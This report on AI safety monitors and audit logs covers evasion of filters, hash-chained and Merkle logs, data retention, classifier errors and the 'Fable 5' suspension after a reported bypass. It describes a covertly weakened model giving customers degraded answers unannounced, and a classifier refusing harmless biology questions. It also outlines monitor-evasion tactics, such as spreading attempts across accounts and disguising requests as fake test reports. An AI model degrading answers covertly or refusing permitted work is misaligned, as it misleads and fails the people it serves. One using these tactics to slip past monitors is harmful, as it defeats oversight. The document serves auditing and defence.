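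The result about prompts also doesn't settle what happens when a company monitors answers. If the model uncovers a hidden request and replies with obviously harmful text, an output classifier can still catch it. Ball and colleagues have a separate theorem for output filters, including filters that run longer than the model, but it covers answers whose harm is itself hard to recognise. These might include some malicious software, since a reviewer can't always tell what a long program will do without running it, but a plain recipe for a weapon doesn't fit well. The theorem again relies on a specially constructed model, and also on a specially constructed definition of harm.

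Two further theorems cover cases where the model and the evader share a secret key, or where the evader uses the model's public key. In both cases, even a filter with much more computing time can't recognise the harmful prompts. These theorems need a weaker cryptographic assumption, but they require a model that cooperates with the evader. A company that trusts its own model may reasonably worry less about this kind of evasion than one that rents a model whose training it can't inspect.

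Ball and colleagues conclude that filters outside the model can't guarantee safety. Activation probes only partly fit that setting because they use the main model's internal calculations. If the model has uncovered a hidden request, its activations may contain some trace of it, which a probe could use with almost no extra computation. This is a theoretical reason to prefer designs like Anthropic's final cascade, though a simple probe may not detect the trace.

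### Costly and detectable evasion

Neither theorem rules out a monitor that most people lack the resources to evade. Vassilev recommends aiming for this, and in NIST's announcement he describes the goal as a state where "the cost of finding new exploits exceeds attackers' resources". To get there, a company would search constantly for new attacks, update its guardrails when it finds one, and prepare to limit the damage and recover when an attack succeeds. Banks and computer security teams already accept defences of this kind.

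Evading the monitor takes time and makes the model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on difficult science questions while using two evasion methods that had worked against older classifiers. The model normally answered 74.2% correctly, but only 49% with one method and 32.3% with the other. An assistant that is wrong half the time may be of little use to someone who lacks the expertise to spot its mistakes. The difference between the two methods also suggests that a better one could reduce accuracy less.

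The cost per user of finding a bypass can fall quickly once people share it. If the search takes 30 hours of work worth $100 an hour, it costs $3,000, but if 1,000 people use the result, the average cost is $3 each. How soon the company finds and closes a shared bypass may therefore matter as much as how long the bypass took to find. A company that reports its testers' hours but not its usual repair time gives only part of the information needed to estimate the cost of evasion.

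Evasion is easiest to detect while the user is still searching for a prompt that works. Anthropic's attackers made about 114 attempts an hour on the final design. At that rate, they would have made roughly 3,400 attempts in the 30 hours before the one serious breach. On a live service, an account that sent thousands of requests about chemical weapons in a few days should stand out, and the company could ban it before the user succeeded. This assumes that the monitor flags a good share of the failed attempts and that somebody reviews accounts as well as single requests.

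An evader can make the search for a wording that gets past the monitor less visible by spreading it over several accounts, or by practising on a publicly available classifier that makes similar mistakes. The successful request then appears in the log as an ordinary unflagged entry. It therefore makes sense for auditors to look at what accounts did after a run of flags. If an account triggers 200 flags for malicious software and then continues on the same subject with none, the user may have given up on the forbidden part or found a wording that works. A person would need to read some of the unflagged conversations to find out which.

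If the company has good evidence of how much effort evasion takes and how often the monitor detects it, it can reasonably claim that casual users rarely got forbidden help. It can also claim that skilled testers needed a stated number of hours and attempts to evade a particular version of the monitor for a particular kind of request. Records of its account reviews and repairs can show that it looked for persistent evaders and acted on what it found. These claims fit rules that ask for robust safeguards, such as the EU's Code of Practice, better than they fit rules or promises that allow no violations.

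Even excellent results from adaptive tests can't show that the assistant in the June example never helped anyone write malicious software, because one person with a working bypass could have gotten help all month without being flagged.

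## What does an audit log record, and can the log be trusted?

An auditor who suspects that users got past the monitor has to work out from individual log entries why the monitor let those requests through. That is possible only if each entry contains enough detail and nobody has changed it since.

### The fields of one entry

The table shows an invented entry for the malicious-software example. On 17 June, a user asked for help with a program, and the monitor let the answer through.

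| Field | Invented entry | Question that nobody can answer without it |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence number | 4,182,077 | Does the log have a gap here? |
| Time | 17 June 2026, 14:03:22 UTC | Which settings were in force? |
| Request and answer, or their hashes | Two hashes, with the text stored elsewhere | Is this the exchange in dispute, and did it break the rule? |
| Main model version | assistant-4.2 | Which model wrote the answer? |
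| Classifier version | malware-7 | Which accuracy tests apply to this decision? |
| Policy version | cyber-12 | What did the rule forbid that day? |
| Score | 0.72 | Was this a close call? |
| Threshold | 0.75 | Why did this score not lead to a flag? |
| Action | No flag, answer delivered | Did the user receive the answer? |
| Reviewer | None | Did a person check the decision? |
| Hash of the previous entry | 9f3c… | Has anyone altered the log? |

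*Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (Solozobov, 2026) describes a fraud detection case in which an investigator needs both the score and the threshold. A transaction scores 0.72, passes because the threshold for review is 0.75, and later turns out to be fraudulent. The investigator has to ask whether the model scored the transaction badly or the threshold was wrong for that type of transaction.

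Suppose an engineer had raised the threshold from 0.70 to 0.75 in May. The auditor could see from the entry that the old setting would have flagged this request, and could count the June entries with scores between 0.70 and 0.75 to find out how many flags the change removed. The auditor couldn't do that count if the log contained only the words "not flagged". *Auditable Decision Models with Learned Abstention and Real-Time Steering* (2026) proposes storing the model's probabilities and the policy version with each decision, so that reviewers can replay old decisions and compare policies.

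Entries about requests don't show who changed the threshold or why. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, propose keeping setting changes, approvals and waivers in the same log as the monitor's flags. For the May change, the log would then contain the engineer's name, the new setting and any approval. If a manager approved the change a week after it took effect, the order of the entries would show that. But Ojewale and colleagues point out that a log shows the order of events, not their causes, so a fall in flags after the change might still have another explanation.

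A company can adopt a detailed format and still record very little. *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) sets out a format with six groups of fields, from the inputs to any human override. Only ten fields are compulsory at every level of detail. They include the time, the sequence number, the decision and whether a person overrode it, but not the score or the model version. Companies choose the level according to risk and traffic, and a reader couldn't answer many of the questions in the table from a log at the lowest level.

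The format is stricter about recording human actions. If a reviewer overrides the system, the entry must contain both decisions, the reviewer's role or pseudonym, and the reason. It also has a field for the time between the system's output and the human action. This is useful because a reviewer who changed 200 decisions in three seconds each probably didn't read the conversations.

### Hash chains

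Anyone who can edit the log could change an entry from "answer delivered" to "blocked" before an audit. Tamper-evident logging lets the auditor detect such a change, though it doesn't prevent it. Article 12 of the EU's AI Act doesn't require tamper-evident logging, although Solozobov describes the Act as if it did.

The method relies on a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a short, fixed-length code. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 256 bits. Changing one character of the text gives a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same one. In a hash chain, the code for each entry also depends on the code before it:

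h_j = H(h_{j−1} ‖ e_j)

Here e_j is the entry at position j, h_{j−1} is the hash from the previous position, ‖ means joining the two, and H is the hash function. The first entry uses a fixed starting value.

If somebody edits entry 4,182,077, its hash changes and no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. To check the log, an auditor recalculates every hash in order. Software built by Ojewale and colleagues does this and reports the position of the first mismatch. *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows* (Kao, 2026) proves that two different logs of the same length can end in the same hash only if someone has found two different inputs with the same hash.

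A chain also means that a company has to correct its records by adding entries instead of editing old ones. If staff discover in August that the June request was a real violation, in Solozobov's format they add a new entry that refers to the old one, so the auditor can read both the original decision and the later finding.

The chain gives much less protection when the company holds the only copy. An employee with full access could edit an entry and recalculate every later hash, and the new chain would pass the check. Deleting the last 1,000 entries is even easier, because the shorter chain is still valid. Ojewale and colleagues write that replaying the chain confirms that nobody has truncated the log, but this is true only if the auditor already knows what the final hash should be. They also suggest depositing hashes with an external timestamping service, which would solve the problem.

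### Merkle trees and outside witnesses

An auditor who wants to verify one entry in a hash chain may have to recalculate millions of hashes. A Merkle tree makes this much faster. The system hashes each entry, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then repeats this until a single value remains, called the root, which changes if any entry changes. With eight entries, there are eight hashes, then four, then two, then the root.

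To prove that the third entry is in the tree, the company supplies the hash of the fourth entry, the combined hash of the first two, and the combined hash of the last four. The auditor hashes the third entry, combines the result with those three values in turn, and checks that the final hash equals the root. The proof grows much more slowly than the log. In *Right to History*, Zhang (2026) measured a proof of 448 bytes for a log of 10,000 entries, which is 14 hashes of 32 bytes each. A log of ten million entries would need 24 hashes.

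The company signs the root and gives it to an outside party, such as an auditor or a public log. If that party received the root on 30 June, the company can't alter the June entries afterwards without detection. A second type of proof, a consistency proof, shows that an earlier log is the beginning of a later one. The auditor can use it the following spring to check that the company has only added entries since June.

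This method already works at large scale in Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify secure websites. But Zhang notes that outside parties have to compare the roots they receive, because a dishonest operator could show one version of the log to an auditor and another to a customer. Zhang's system, which records the actions of AI agents on personal computers, doesn't yet do this. Someone with full control of the machine could stop the program, edit the stored data and rebuild the tree.

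A company that sends out a root every night can still rewrite that day's entries before sending it. The auditor should also get the key for checking signatures from a separate source, since anyone who replaced the log could have replaced a key stored beside it.

Sequence numbers can expose a deleted entry but not one that was never written, because a request that bypasses the logging software never receives a number. An auditor could compare the number of entries with an independent count, such as billing records, but this works only if both systems count the same thing. A log can also contain false entries. Solozobov cites a secure log that Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey designed in 1999, which protects entries made before a break-in but can't stop the intruder from adding false ones afterwards.

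Wrong verdicts are a more common problem for monitors than altered logs. If the classifier gave a request for malicious software a score of 0.02 and so didn't flag it, the hash chain lets an auditor confirm that the score wasn't changed later, but not that it was correct.

### When is an entry safely stored?

Many systems answer the user first and write the log entry a moment later, because writing to disk is slow. If the machine loses power in between, the user has received an answer that the log doesn't record. Beshane (2026), in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*, argues that no cryptographic method can remove this gap, so the system should at least report accurately whether an entry has reached permanent storage.

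Beshane built a prototype that issues a signed receipt for each decision. In its fastest mode, the receipt is marked not durable because the operating system may still be holding the log entry in memory. In the two slower modes, the prototype tells the operating system to write the entry to the storage device and waits for confirmation before issuing a receipt marked durable. If a write fails, the prototype stops taking requests, because continuing would leave a gap in the log.

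Beshane tested each mode with three prompt sizes and three numbers of simultaneous workers, repeating each combination 20 times on one Apple computer. The table gives the results for four workers and 2,048-byte prompts.

| Mode | Median time per request | Requests per second |
|---|---|---|
| Decision only, no log | 0.0009 milliseconds | 1.7 million |
| Signed entry, possibly still in memory | 0.14 milliseconds | 27,193 |
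| Signed entry, confirmed in storage | 16 milliseconds | about 242 |

Waiting for storage made the log about 112 times slower. Adding workers didn't help, because the prototype writes entries one at a time to keep them in order. With eight workers, it still handled about 243 requests a second, and each request waited about 32 milliseconds.

This would be fast enough for many companies. Ten million conversations a month is about four a second on average, and users would hardly notice 16 milliseconds when the model takes seconds to answer. A company with thousands of requests a second would need several logs or would have to write entries in batches. Losing a few entries in a crash barely affects a monthly total, but it could matter a great deal if an investigator wants to examine one of them.

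The prototype can also group entries into Merkle trees and sign the roots. Signing a tree of 100,000 entries took 97 milliseconds. A customer who keeps a receipt can later demand the matching entry and proof that it is in the tree, which makes it harder for the company to drop that entry unnoticed.

Beshane clearly states the limits of the receipts. A dishonest operator could still leave out entries before signing the tree, keep two versions of the log, or restore an old copy of the whole directory. The prototype doesn't check whether the model name, user name or time it is given is correct. It also can't prove that the model or classifier ran, and Beshane doesn't claim that it satisfies any law. The tests used a simple text-matching rule instead of a classifier and didn't include network delays.

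An earlier version of the system was advertised with a more ambitious cryptographic proof. Beshane acknowledges that the released code didn't reproduce the claimed performance, and removed the proof component, which was a dummy. An auditor offered a "cryptographically verified" log should ask which statement the cryptography verifies.

### A complete log that can't settle the question

A company can meet a duty to keep records and still have no record that answers the legal question in a dispute. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (Janssen, 2026) proposes a test for whether a record can support a yes-or-no finding about particular events, such as whether protected data left a company. The test excludes broader judgments, such as whether a system is fair. To pass, a record must identify which events belong to the relevant legal category and show the relationship between events that the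 answer depends on.

Janssen's main example involves two AI agents in one organisation. The first may read a "deal room" that contains confidential information about a planned transaction. The second may send messages to a trading desk. The organisation must keep the confidential information away from the traders. Suppose the log contains two entries:

- 10:02, agent A read a file in the deal room, permitted
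- 10:05, agent B sent a message to the trading desk, permitted

The second message might repeat what the first agent had read, or it might be about a meeting room. The log would be identical in both cases, even with a perfect hash chain. To find out whether the barrier held, an investigator needs to know that the file was confidential, that the desk was on the other side of the barrier, and whether the message drew on the file.

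A richer log that traced information from one agent to the other could prove some breaches, but the absence of a recorded link wouldn't prove that the barrier held. As Janssen acknowledges, a summary can erase the record of where information came from, and a person can read something on one screen and type it into another.

In AI monitors, a classifier usually assigns the legal category, and it can be wrong. If it labels a confidential file as ordinary, the log will contain a category and a complete trail but still support the wrong finding. Janssen presents the two requirements as necessary but not sufficient, and lists false labels among the ways a record can fail.

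The argument is close to true by definition, since its premise is that the log lacks certain information and its conclusion is that the log can't supply it. Investigators also combine logs with other evidence, such as the messages themselves or interviews with staff. Janssen plans to test the idea by giving three groups of experts the same cases, with more detailed records for each successive group, but has not reported results. If the experts with the least detailed logs did as well as those with the most detailed, the criterion would be wrong or trivial in that setting.

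The EU's AI Act requires both event logs and effective human oversight. Janssen argues that a log can satisfy the first requirement without providing evidence of the second, which is a useful point to check in a compliance plan. To show that a reviewer had the authority and time to stop an answer, the log would need to record the reviewer's permissions, when the flag arrived and when the user received the answer.

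### Evidence and privacy

The text of the conversation is the most useful field for checking a monitor's verdict, but customers least want anyone to keep it. Under a zero data retention agreement, an AI company processes a customer's prompts and answers without storing them afterwards. These agreements usually have exceptions, such as storage required by law.

In June 2026 Anthropic began to require that prompts and answers be stored for 30 days for its most capable models, including Fable 5. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that the company can detect some attacks only by comparing many requests. In "best-of-N" jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt until one works. Staff can read the stored conversations only through a controlled process, and a separate log records each time they do.

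Anthropic deletes the text of conversations after 30 days unless its automated systems have flagged it or the law requires Anthropic to keep it. This is a reasonable compromise for privacy, but it removes the unflagged text that an auditor needs to find what the monitor missed. A legal duty to keep logs for six months may not help, because a log can record events without storing the conversations.

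OpenAI took a different approach in August. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that its safety systems for zero-retention customers judge each interaction separately. The company is testing a system that looks for patterns across interactions without giving OpenAI access to the text. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that the system would send OpenAI only a narrow safety signal. The text would stay on the customer's infrastructure, or OpenAI would store it encrypted with keys the customer controls. As an example of such a pattern, an OpenAI manager described a user who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access in another.

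Anthropic has since moved toward a similar approach. Its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes storing the monitoring data in cloud storage that the customer controls, with a phased rollout starting later in the autumn. Until then, eligible customers can use Fable 5 and 5.1 with zero retention. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*, flags will go to the customer, and nobody at Anthropic will read them.

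This protects confidential data, but the organisation whose employees may have broken the rules would then hold the evidence and review the flags. An outside party could reduce the risk of tampering by storing Merkle roots of the customer's log, taken at regular intervals, without receiving any of the text, but it couldn't make the customer investigate a flag.

Companies often store a hash in the log instead of the text. If the law requires them to delete personal data, they can erase the text and leave the hash in the permanent chain. How much an investigator can do afterwards depends on what else the company kept.

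| What the company keeps | What an investigator can still do | What the investigator loses |
|---|---|---|
| Text, score and versions | Read the exchange and score it again | Little, if the old classifier still exists |
| Hash, score and versions | Confirm a copy from another source, or recount flags at another threshold | Any way to find misses or similar wording |
| Verdict only | Count flags | Any way to check whether the flags were right |

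Under its older zero-retention agreements, Anthropic normally keeps the results of its safety classifiers but not the inputs or outputs. An auditor could count the flags but would have to ask the customer for the conversations behind them. If the customer supplies a copy, a stored hash can confirm that it matches the original. But changing even a comma produces a different hash, so investigators can't use hashes to search for reworded versions of a known attack.

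Hashes don't always protect privacy either. If a field contains only a date of birth, someone can hash all 36,525 or so dates in a century and find the one that matches. Kao adds that the length of a log entry can reveal something about its contents, since a long entry might indicate a medical scan or a long clinical note. Kao's solution is to make every entry the same size.

### Reconstructing a decision months later

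An investigator who has the text may still be unable to reproduce the monitor's decision. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) ranks the evidence from an AI system by how quickly it disappears. The activations in the processor's memory disappear first, sometimes before the request has finished. The full text that the model received is next, which includes the operator's instructions, the user's message and any retrieved documents. If the system doesn't log that text, it is usually lost when the request ends.

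An activation probe's decisions are especially hard to repeat, because its input is the main model's activations. An investigator would have to run the same version of the main model on the same full text, so a log that stores only the user's message and the probe's version isn't enough.

The investigator's access also limits what anyone can conclude. Dehghantanha and Homayoun imagine a financial firm whose rented AI assistant begins steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The model's supplier can inspect the training data and finds, with high confidence, that poisoned examples caused the behaviour. The firm has logs and retrieved documents but not the model, so it can reconstruct, with only medium confidence, how the assistant operated. A regulator has only the outputs and whatever the firm provides, so it can show that the assistant behaved badly but not why. It later learns that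 the supplier has already updated the model. Nobody has yet tested their method on a collection of real investigations.

To address the last problem, they call for "model version attestation", a verifiable, time-stamped link between an output and the exact model, settings and retrieved material that produced it. No standard method for doing this exists yet. A company that rents its monitor faces the same problem if the supplier retrains the classifier and keeps no copy of the old version. The company could reduce the risk by asking the supplier to sign a version identifier for every decision and to archive each old classifier for as long as the company keeps its logs.

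## How do a monitor's errors change the compliance record?

A company's monthly report, its incident reports and often the training data for its next classifier all draw on the current classifier's flags. A mistake by the current classifier can therefore appear in all of them, even when the log is complete and nobody has altered it.

### Misses and the next version of the monitor

Suppose the monitor gives a request for malicious software a low score and lets the answer through. Staff have no reason to look at the conversation, so nobody writes an incident report, and the June report counts the conversation as harmless. At some companies, staff couldn't read it anyway. For example, Anthropic's controlled process for reading stored business conversations can start with an automated flag, and only a few approved reviewers can use it. These limits protect customers, but they also mean the classifier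 largely determines which conversations a person can check.

A missed violation also affects later training. Anthropic says that when its detection systems flag a problem, its safeguards staff can work on a fix with the teams that train Claude. A violation that the systems miss doesn't start that process.

The same thing happens to a classifier that a company retrains on its own confirmed flags. In the earlier example of a month with 600 ordinary and 400 evasive violations, the monitor caught 570 of the ordinary ones and 180 of the evasive ones. Evasive requests would make up 24% of the new training examples, although they were 40% of the real violations. If the 220 evasive requests it missed all used the same wording, the training set would contain no example of it, and the next version would probably miss it too.

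Testing a new version of the monitor only on violations the old version flagged won't reveal wording that both versions miss. The old version would score 100% on this test, and the new one could score nearly as well.

To close the gap, the company needs examples from sources other than its monitor. Anthropic got one in June 2026, when Amazon researchers reported a way past Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic trained a new classifier on the problem and says it blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. An auditor can ask how many of a classifier's new training examples came from outside reports, attack tests or random samples of unflagged traffic.

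### More flags than staff can read

The monitor in the ten-million-conversation example raises 10,899 flags a month, of which about 8% are real violations. If a reviewer needs five minutes for each flag, reading them all takes about 900 hours a month, which is full-time work for nearly six people. The five minutes is an assumption, because companies publish little about this work. Anthropic's posts on its August biology update and on Fable 5.1 give percentage changes in how often the classifiers intervene, but not the number of flags that staff read. Rao and colleagues list how to balance automated and human-validated monitoring as an open question, and name hiring staff with AI skills as one difficulty.

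Some of this work is moving to customers. Help Net Security points out that under Anthropic's planned system for businesses, the customer's own security team will have to staff the queue.

For some customers, nearly all the flags could be false alarms. In an informal test in June 2026, seconds0 put 120 harmless multiple-choice questions to Fable 5, and the classifier blocked 43 of them. It blocked every question on high-school biology and none on mathematics or philosophy. The overall rate of 36% depends on the mix of subjects, so it doesn't apply to ordinary traffic, but a school's biology department could easily have had many flags in its log without committing any violations.

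Suppose the company with 10,899 flags has enough staff to read 3,000, chosen at random. The staff find about 248 violations. At the end of the month, a manager closes the other 7,899 flags in bulk, and the software marks them all "reviewed".

| | True figure | Figure in the report |
|---|---|---|
| Flags that a person read | 3,000 | 10,899 |
| Real violations among the flags | 900 | 248 |
| Precision | 8.3% | 2.3% |
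| Estimated violations in all traffic, at 90% sensitivity | 1,000 | 276 |

About 652 real violations are now labeled harmless. If the company trains its next classifier on these review results, that classifier will learn to let similar requests through. The low precision also gives managers a reason to raise the threshold.

Raising the threshold would make the report look even better, but the monitor would miss more violations. Suppose a higher threshold cuts false alarms from 9,999 to 2,300 and sensitivity from 90% to 70%. The monitor then raises 3,000 flags, staff read all of them, and precision rises to about 23%, while missed violations rise from 100 to 300 a month.

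The company could have avoided the errors in the table by recording which flags staff read and which they closed unread. Because staff chose the 3,000 at random, the company could then have estimated the 900 violations quite well. If staff had read the highest-scoring flags first, as many teams would, the estimate for the unread flags would probably have been too high.

### Retuning and breaks in the count

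An update to a classifier can greatly change the number of fallbacks even when users behave the same way. Anthropic updated Fable 5's biology classifier on 7 August 2026 and found 85% fewer fallbacks in its own tests. With the same drop, a hospital that had 2,000 fallbacks in July might have about 300 in September for the same questions.

The update may have improved the monitor, but the published figures aren't enough to confirm that. Anthropic verified that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research content (research that could help or harm), but the announcement gives no miss rate. If 10 of every 1,000 old fallbacks were real violations, the new classifier could reduce those 1,000 fallbacks to 150 and still catch all 10 violations, or catch only 5.

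Anthropic has also described the 85% figure in two ways. In August, it was the drop in all biology-related fallbacks. In September, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* described it as the drop in flags on harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. Both drops could be about 85% only if other biology fallbacks also fell by about 85%, or if there were hardly any of them.

The September post has a similar problem with cybersecurity. It describes a 60% drop in false positives, and elsewhere a drop of around 60% in interventions per session in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Part of the change came from a new rule that lets Fable 5.1 look for software vulnerabilities. The old classifier was meant to stop requests to do that, so some of the flags that disappeared weren't errors under the old rule.

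A customer's record of cybersecurity flags for 2026 would have at least two breaks caused by classifier changes. The classifier that Anthropic introduced on 1 July flagged more harmless coding requests, and the September version flagged fewer. Switching models can also cause a break. Amazon Web Services' guide *Claude Fable 5.1* warns that the model's refusal rates are "materially higher" than those of earlier Claude models.

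To measure a break, a company can run the old and new classifiers on the same traffic. The hospital's figures might then look like this:

| Month | Classifier in use | Flags reported | Flags from the new classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | Old | 2,000 | 300 |
| September | New | 450 | 450 |

The reported count fell by 78%, but flags counted by the new classifier rose by half. The increase could mean more misconduct or only more biology questions, and someone should find out which. A chart should end the old classifier's line on 6 August and start a separate line for the new one on 7 August. A note should give both classifier versions, their thresholds, any change in the rule, and the results from the traffic that both classifiers scored.

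This comparison needs planning, because a company that deletes text after 30 days will have lost most of July's conversations by mid-August. The hospital rents its monitor and can't run the old classifier itself. It could adjust its July count by Anthropic's 85%, but that figure is an average across Anthropic's products. A school would probably see a larger fall. A drug developer would probably see a smaller one, because Fable 5 still sends professional research questions to another model.

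### A bypass found later

When somebody discovers a way past a monitor, every unflagged entry since the weakness first existed comes into doubt. For the bypass that Amazon's researchers found, this period ran only from Fable 5's release on 9 June to its suspension on 12 June, after a US export-control order. Anthropic brought the model back on 1 July with the new classifier. It kept prompts and answers for at least 30 days, so it had eight days to run the new classifier over the old traffic before 9 July, when it could have deleted the earliest text. Anthropic's post about the return doesn't mention doing so.

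Anthropic argues that this bypass was minor because less capable models found the same vulnerabilities and every model it tested could write the one piece of attack code in the report. If the bypass was minor, the doubtful entries probably conceal little serious harm, but the company would still need to rescan them to count the violations.

Most weaknesses will last longer than three days. Suppose the company with the June log started using a classifier called malware-7 on 4 May. On 20 August a researcher shows that it misses requests for malicious software when they are written as fake test reports. Engineers find that the previous version, malware-6, catches these requests, so the weakness probably began on 4 May. By the time they install a corrected version on 24 August, 113 days of log entries are in doubt.

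The company should first stop deleting text. It keeps conversations for 30 days, so on 20 August the oldest ones date from 21 July. If it waits until the new classifier is ready, it will lose four more days of conversations.

| Period | What the company still has | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| 4 May to 20 July (78 days) | Scores, versions, account names, and the text of flagged requests | Look for accounts that it later finds using the bypass |
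| 21 July to 24 August (35 days) | The same, plus the text of unflagged requests | Run the new classifier on everything and read the new flags |

Suppose the rescan finds 60 violations from 12 accounts. At the same rate, there would have been about 134 in the first 78 days. This estimate is little better than a guess, because a bypass may spread as users share it, or one busy user may have stopped in July. The company can look up the 12 accounts in its older records. A run of flags followed by none might show when each user found the bypass. The rescan can also miss violations the new classifier doesn't recognise.

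The company should correct the June report's conclusion that users rarely got help with malicious software, but it should keep the report's figures, because the monitor did raise a few dozen flags that month. The correction should be a dated note that identifies the weakness and the period it affected, gives the results of the rescan, and states that the company can't rescan June because the last of that month's text was gone by 30 July.

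Whether old traffic can be rescanned may soon depend more on customers. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that Anthropic abandoned its 30-day retention rule for business customers less than three months after introducing it. According to The Stack, customers will set their own retention policies under the replacement. One customer might then be able to rescan a year of traffic and another only a week. Until the replacement takes effect, Anthropic will normally have no text to rescan for customers who use the models with zero retention.

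### Fable 5's hidden safeguard

A customer's own log can also be wrong because the supplier changed an answer without telling anyone. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June, it included a safeguard against requests to help develop the most advanced language models, for example by building the systems that train them. Fable 5 still answered these requests, but Anthropic deliberately made the answers less useful. Unlike the biology and cybersecurity safeguards, this one did not send the request to another model or notify the user.

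In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger thezvi quotes the methods from the original system card. Anthropic could alter the prompt, add "steering vectors" to the model's activations to push its behaviour in a chosen direction, or use a small set of specially trained weights. The company expected these methods to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations sent an average amount of traffic, about 30% of their requests would have been affected. They probably sent more, which would make the share lower.

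A customer's log would presumably have shown an ordinary answer from Fable 5. That entry would have been accurate in a narrow sense, but an engineer who got poor advice on a training system would have blamed the model or the prompt. A customer comparing models before buying one could have gotten wrong test results for the same reason. An auditor could not have discovered the problem from the log either, however well the customer protected it from tampering.

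Anthropic disclosed the safeguard in a 319-page document, and AI researchers objected within hours. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that the company apologised and said it had made "the wrong tradeoff". Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, reproduces Anthropic's fuller explanation that users can probe a visible safeguard, so the company would have needed more time to make one robust, whereas it could target a hidden safeguard more narrowly and release it quickly with few false alarms. Hiding the safeguard is an advantage against people trying to evade a monitor, but it leaves every affected customer with an inaccurate record.

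Anthropic promised that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 and that software customers would receive a reason for each refusal. The statement covers future requests and includes no offer to identify the answers Anthropic had already weakened.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) now has a changelog, dated 11 June, that lists the sections Anthropic rewrote to describe the new safeguard. This is a good model for correcting a compliance report, except that Anthropic replaced the original description in the main text. A customer who wants the exact wording that applied on 9 June needs an old copy or a blog that quoted it. A company that corrects a report should keep the earlier version available.

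Customers can now record much more about what happened to a request. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, each response names the model that produced it, a marker shows where the request passed from one model to another, and a list of attempts shows which models ran. The reason for a refusal can be a category such as "cyber" or "bio", or blank.

Customers can still easily miscount refusals and fallbacks. A refusal arrives with the same success code as an ordinary answer, so a log of errors alone will contain no refusals. After a conversation falls back to the weaker model, the system may send later messages straight to that model for about an hour without adding a new marker. If the fallback happens at the start of a ten-message conversation, a customer who counts markers would record one fallback, although the weaker model answered all ten messages. The customer can avoid this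 by saving the model's name and the list of attempts for every response. *Fallbacks*, the UK AI Security Institute's guide to its testing software, describes a tool that already records which model produced each answer.

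## How have governments and courts treated monitoring records?

When the US government restricted Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026, it acted on a report that researchers had got past the monitor, and the monitor's logs barely came up in the public debate. Families suing OpenAI, by contrast, cite its monitor's flags as proof that the company knew a user was in danger.

### The suspension of Fable 5

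Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. The two share an underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and only a small number of partners could use it, for defensive cybersecurity. Amazon researchers found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit one. On 12 June, the government ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals from both models, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

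The government has explained its concern only in outline. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter gave no specific details. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, reports that the administration described a jailbreak reported by a "highly credible trusted partner". In its account, the Commerce Department acted after Anthropic did not immediately fix the bypass and disable access. ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"* adds that Amazon reportedly told Anthropic first, and that Amazon's chief executive also spoke to officials about the most advanced models in general. These sources do not establish what the government thought an attacker could do with the bypass.

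Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow. It described the technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. Kate Moussouris, a security expert quoted in Willison (2026), confirmed that description. Anthropic also argued that the capability was available elsewhere. Its later tests of other models supported this claim for the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report.

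The second argument is better evidence about harm than about the monitor. If a small model such as Haiku 4.5 can write the same attack code, stopping Fable 5 from writing it protects nobody. But the classifier still let through something Anthropic had set it to stop. The tests covered only what Amazon's researchers had obtained. To find out whether the technique could do more damage, testers would have to try it on code whose flaws only Fable 5 can find, and Anthropic reports no such test in its two posts.

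Anthropic objected most strongly to the standard the order implied. It argued that if one narrow bypass justified recalling a model, no developer could release a new one. This is partly persuasive, since the UK AI Security Institute found a bypass in every system it tested. However, a government could reasonably be stricter with a model that is much more capable than its rivals, because the next bypass might expose a capability that other models lack.

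In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig calls the order an escalation in the use of export controls. CNAS says the government had never used these powers to restrict an AI model. It recommends a standing process in which officials would reproduce a reported jailbreak, try it on other companies' models and judge its severity before choosing a response. The government approved Mythos 5 for some American organisations on 26 June. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available again the next day.

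### The evidence offered for its return

Anthropic's main evidence was its claim that the new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The company doesn't say how many attempts this figure is based on. A tester would need about 300 attempts without a miss to be 95% confident that the true rate was above 99%. If the rate were exactly 99% and attempts were independent, a user would have an even chance of getting through at least once in 69 attempts. Anthropic adds that the few answers that get through may contain information too vague to help an attacker, which, if right, matters more than the percentage blocked.

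The 99% figure is weak evidence about other techniques. A classifier trained on one technique will probably catch close variants of it, but may do no better than before against an unrelated one.

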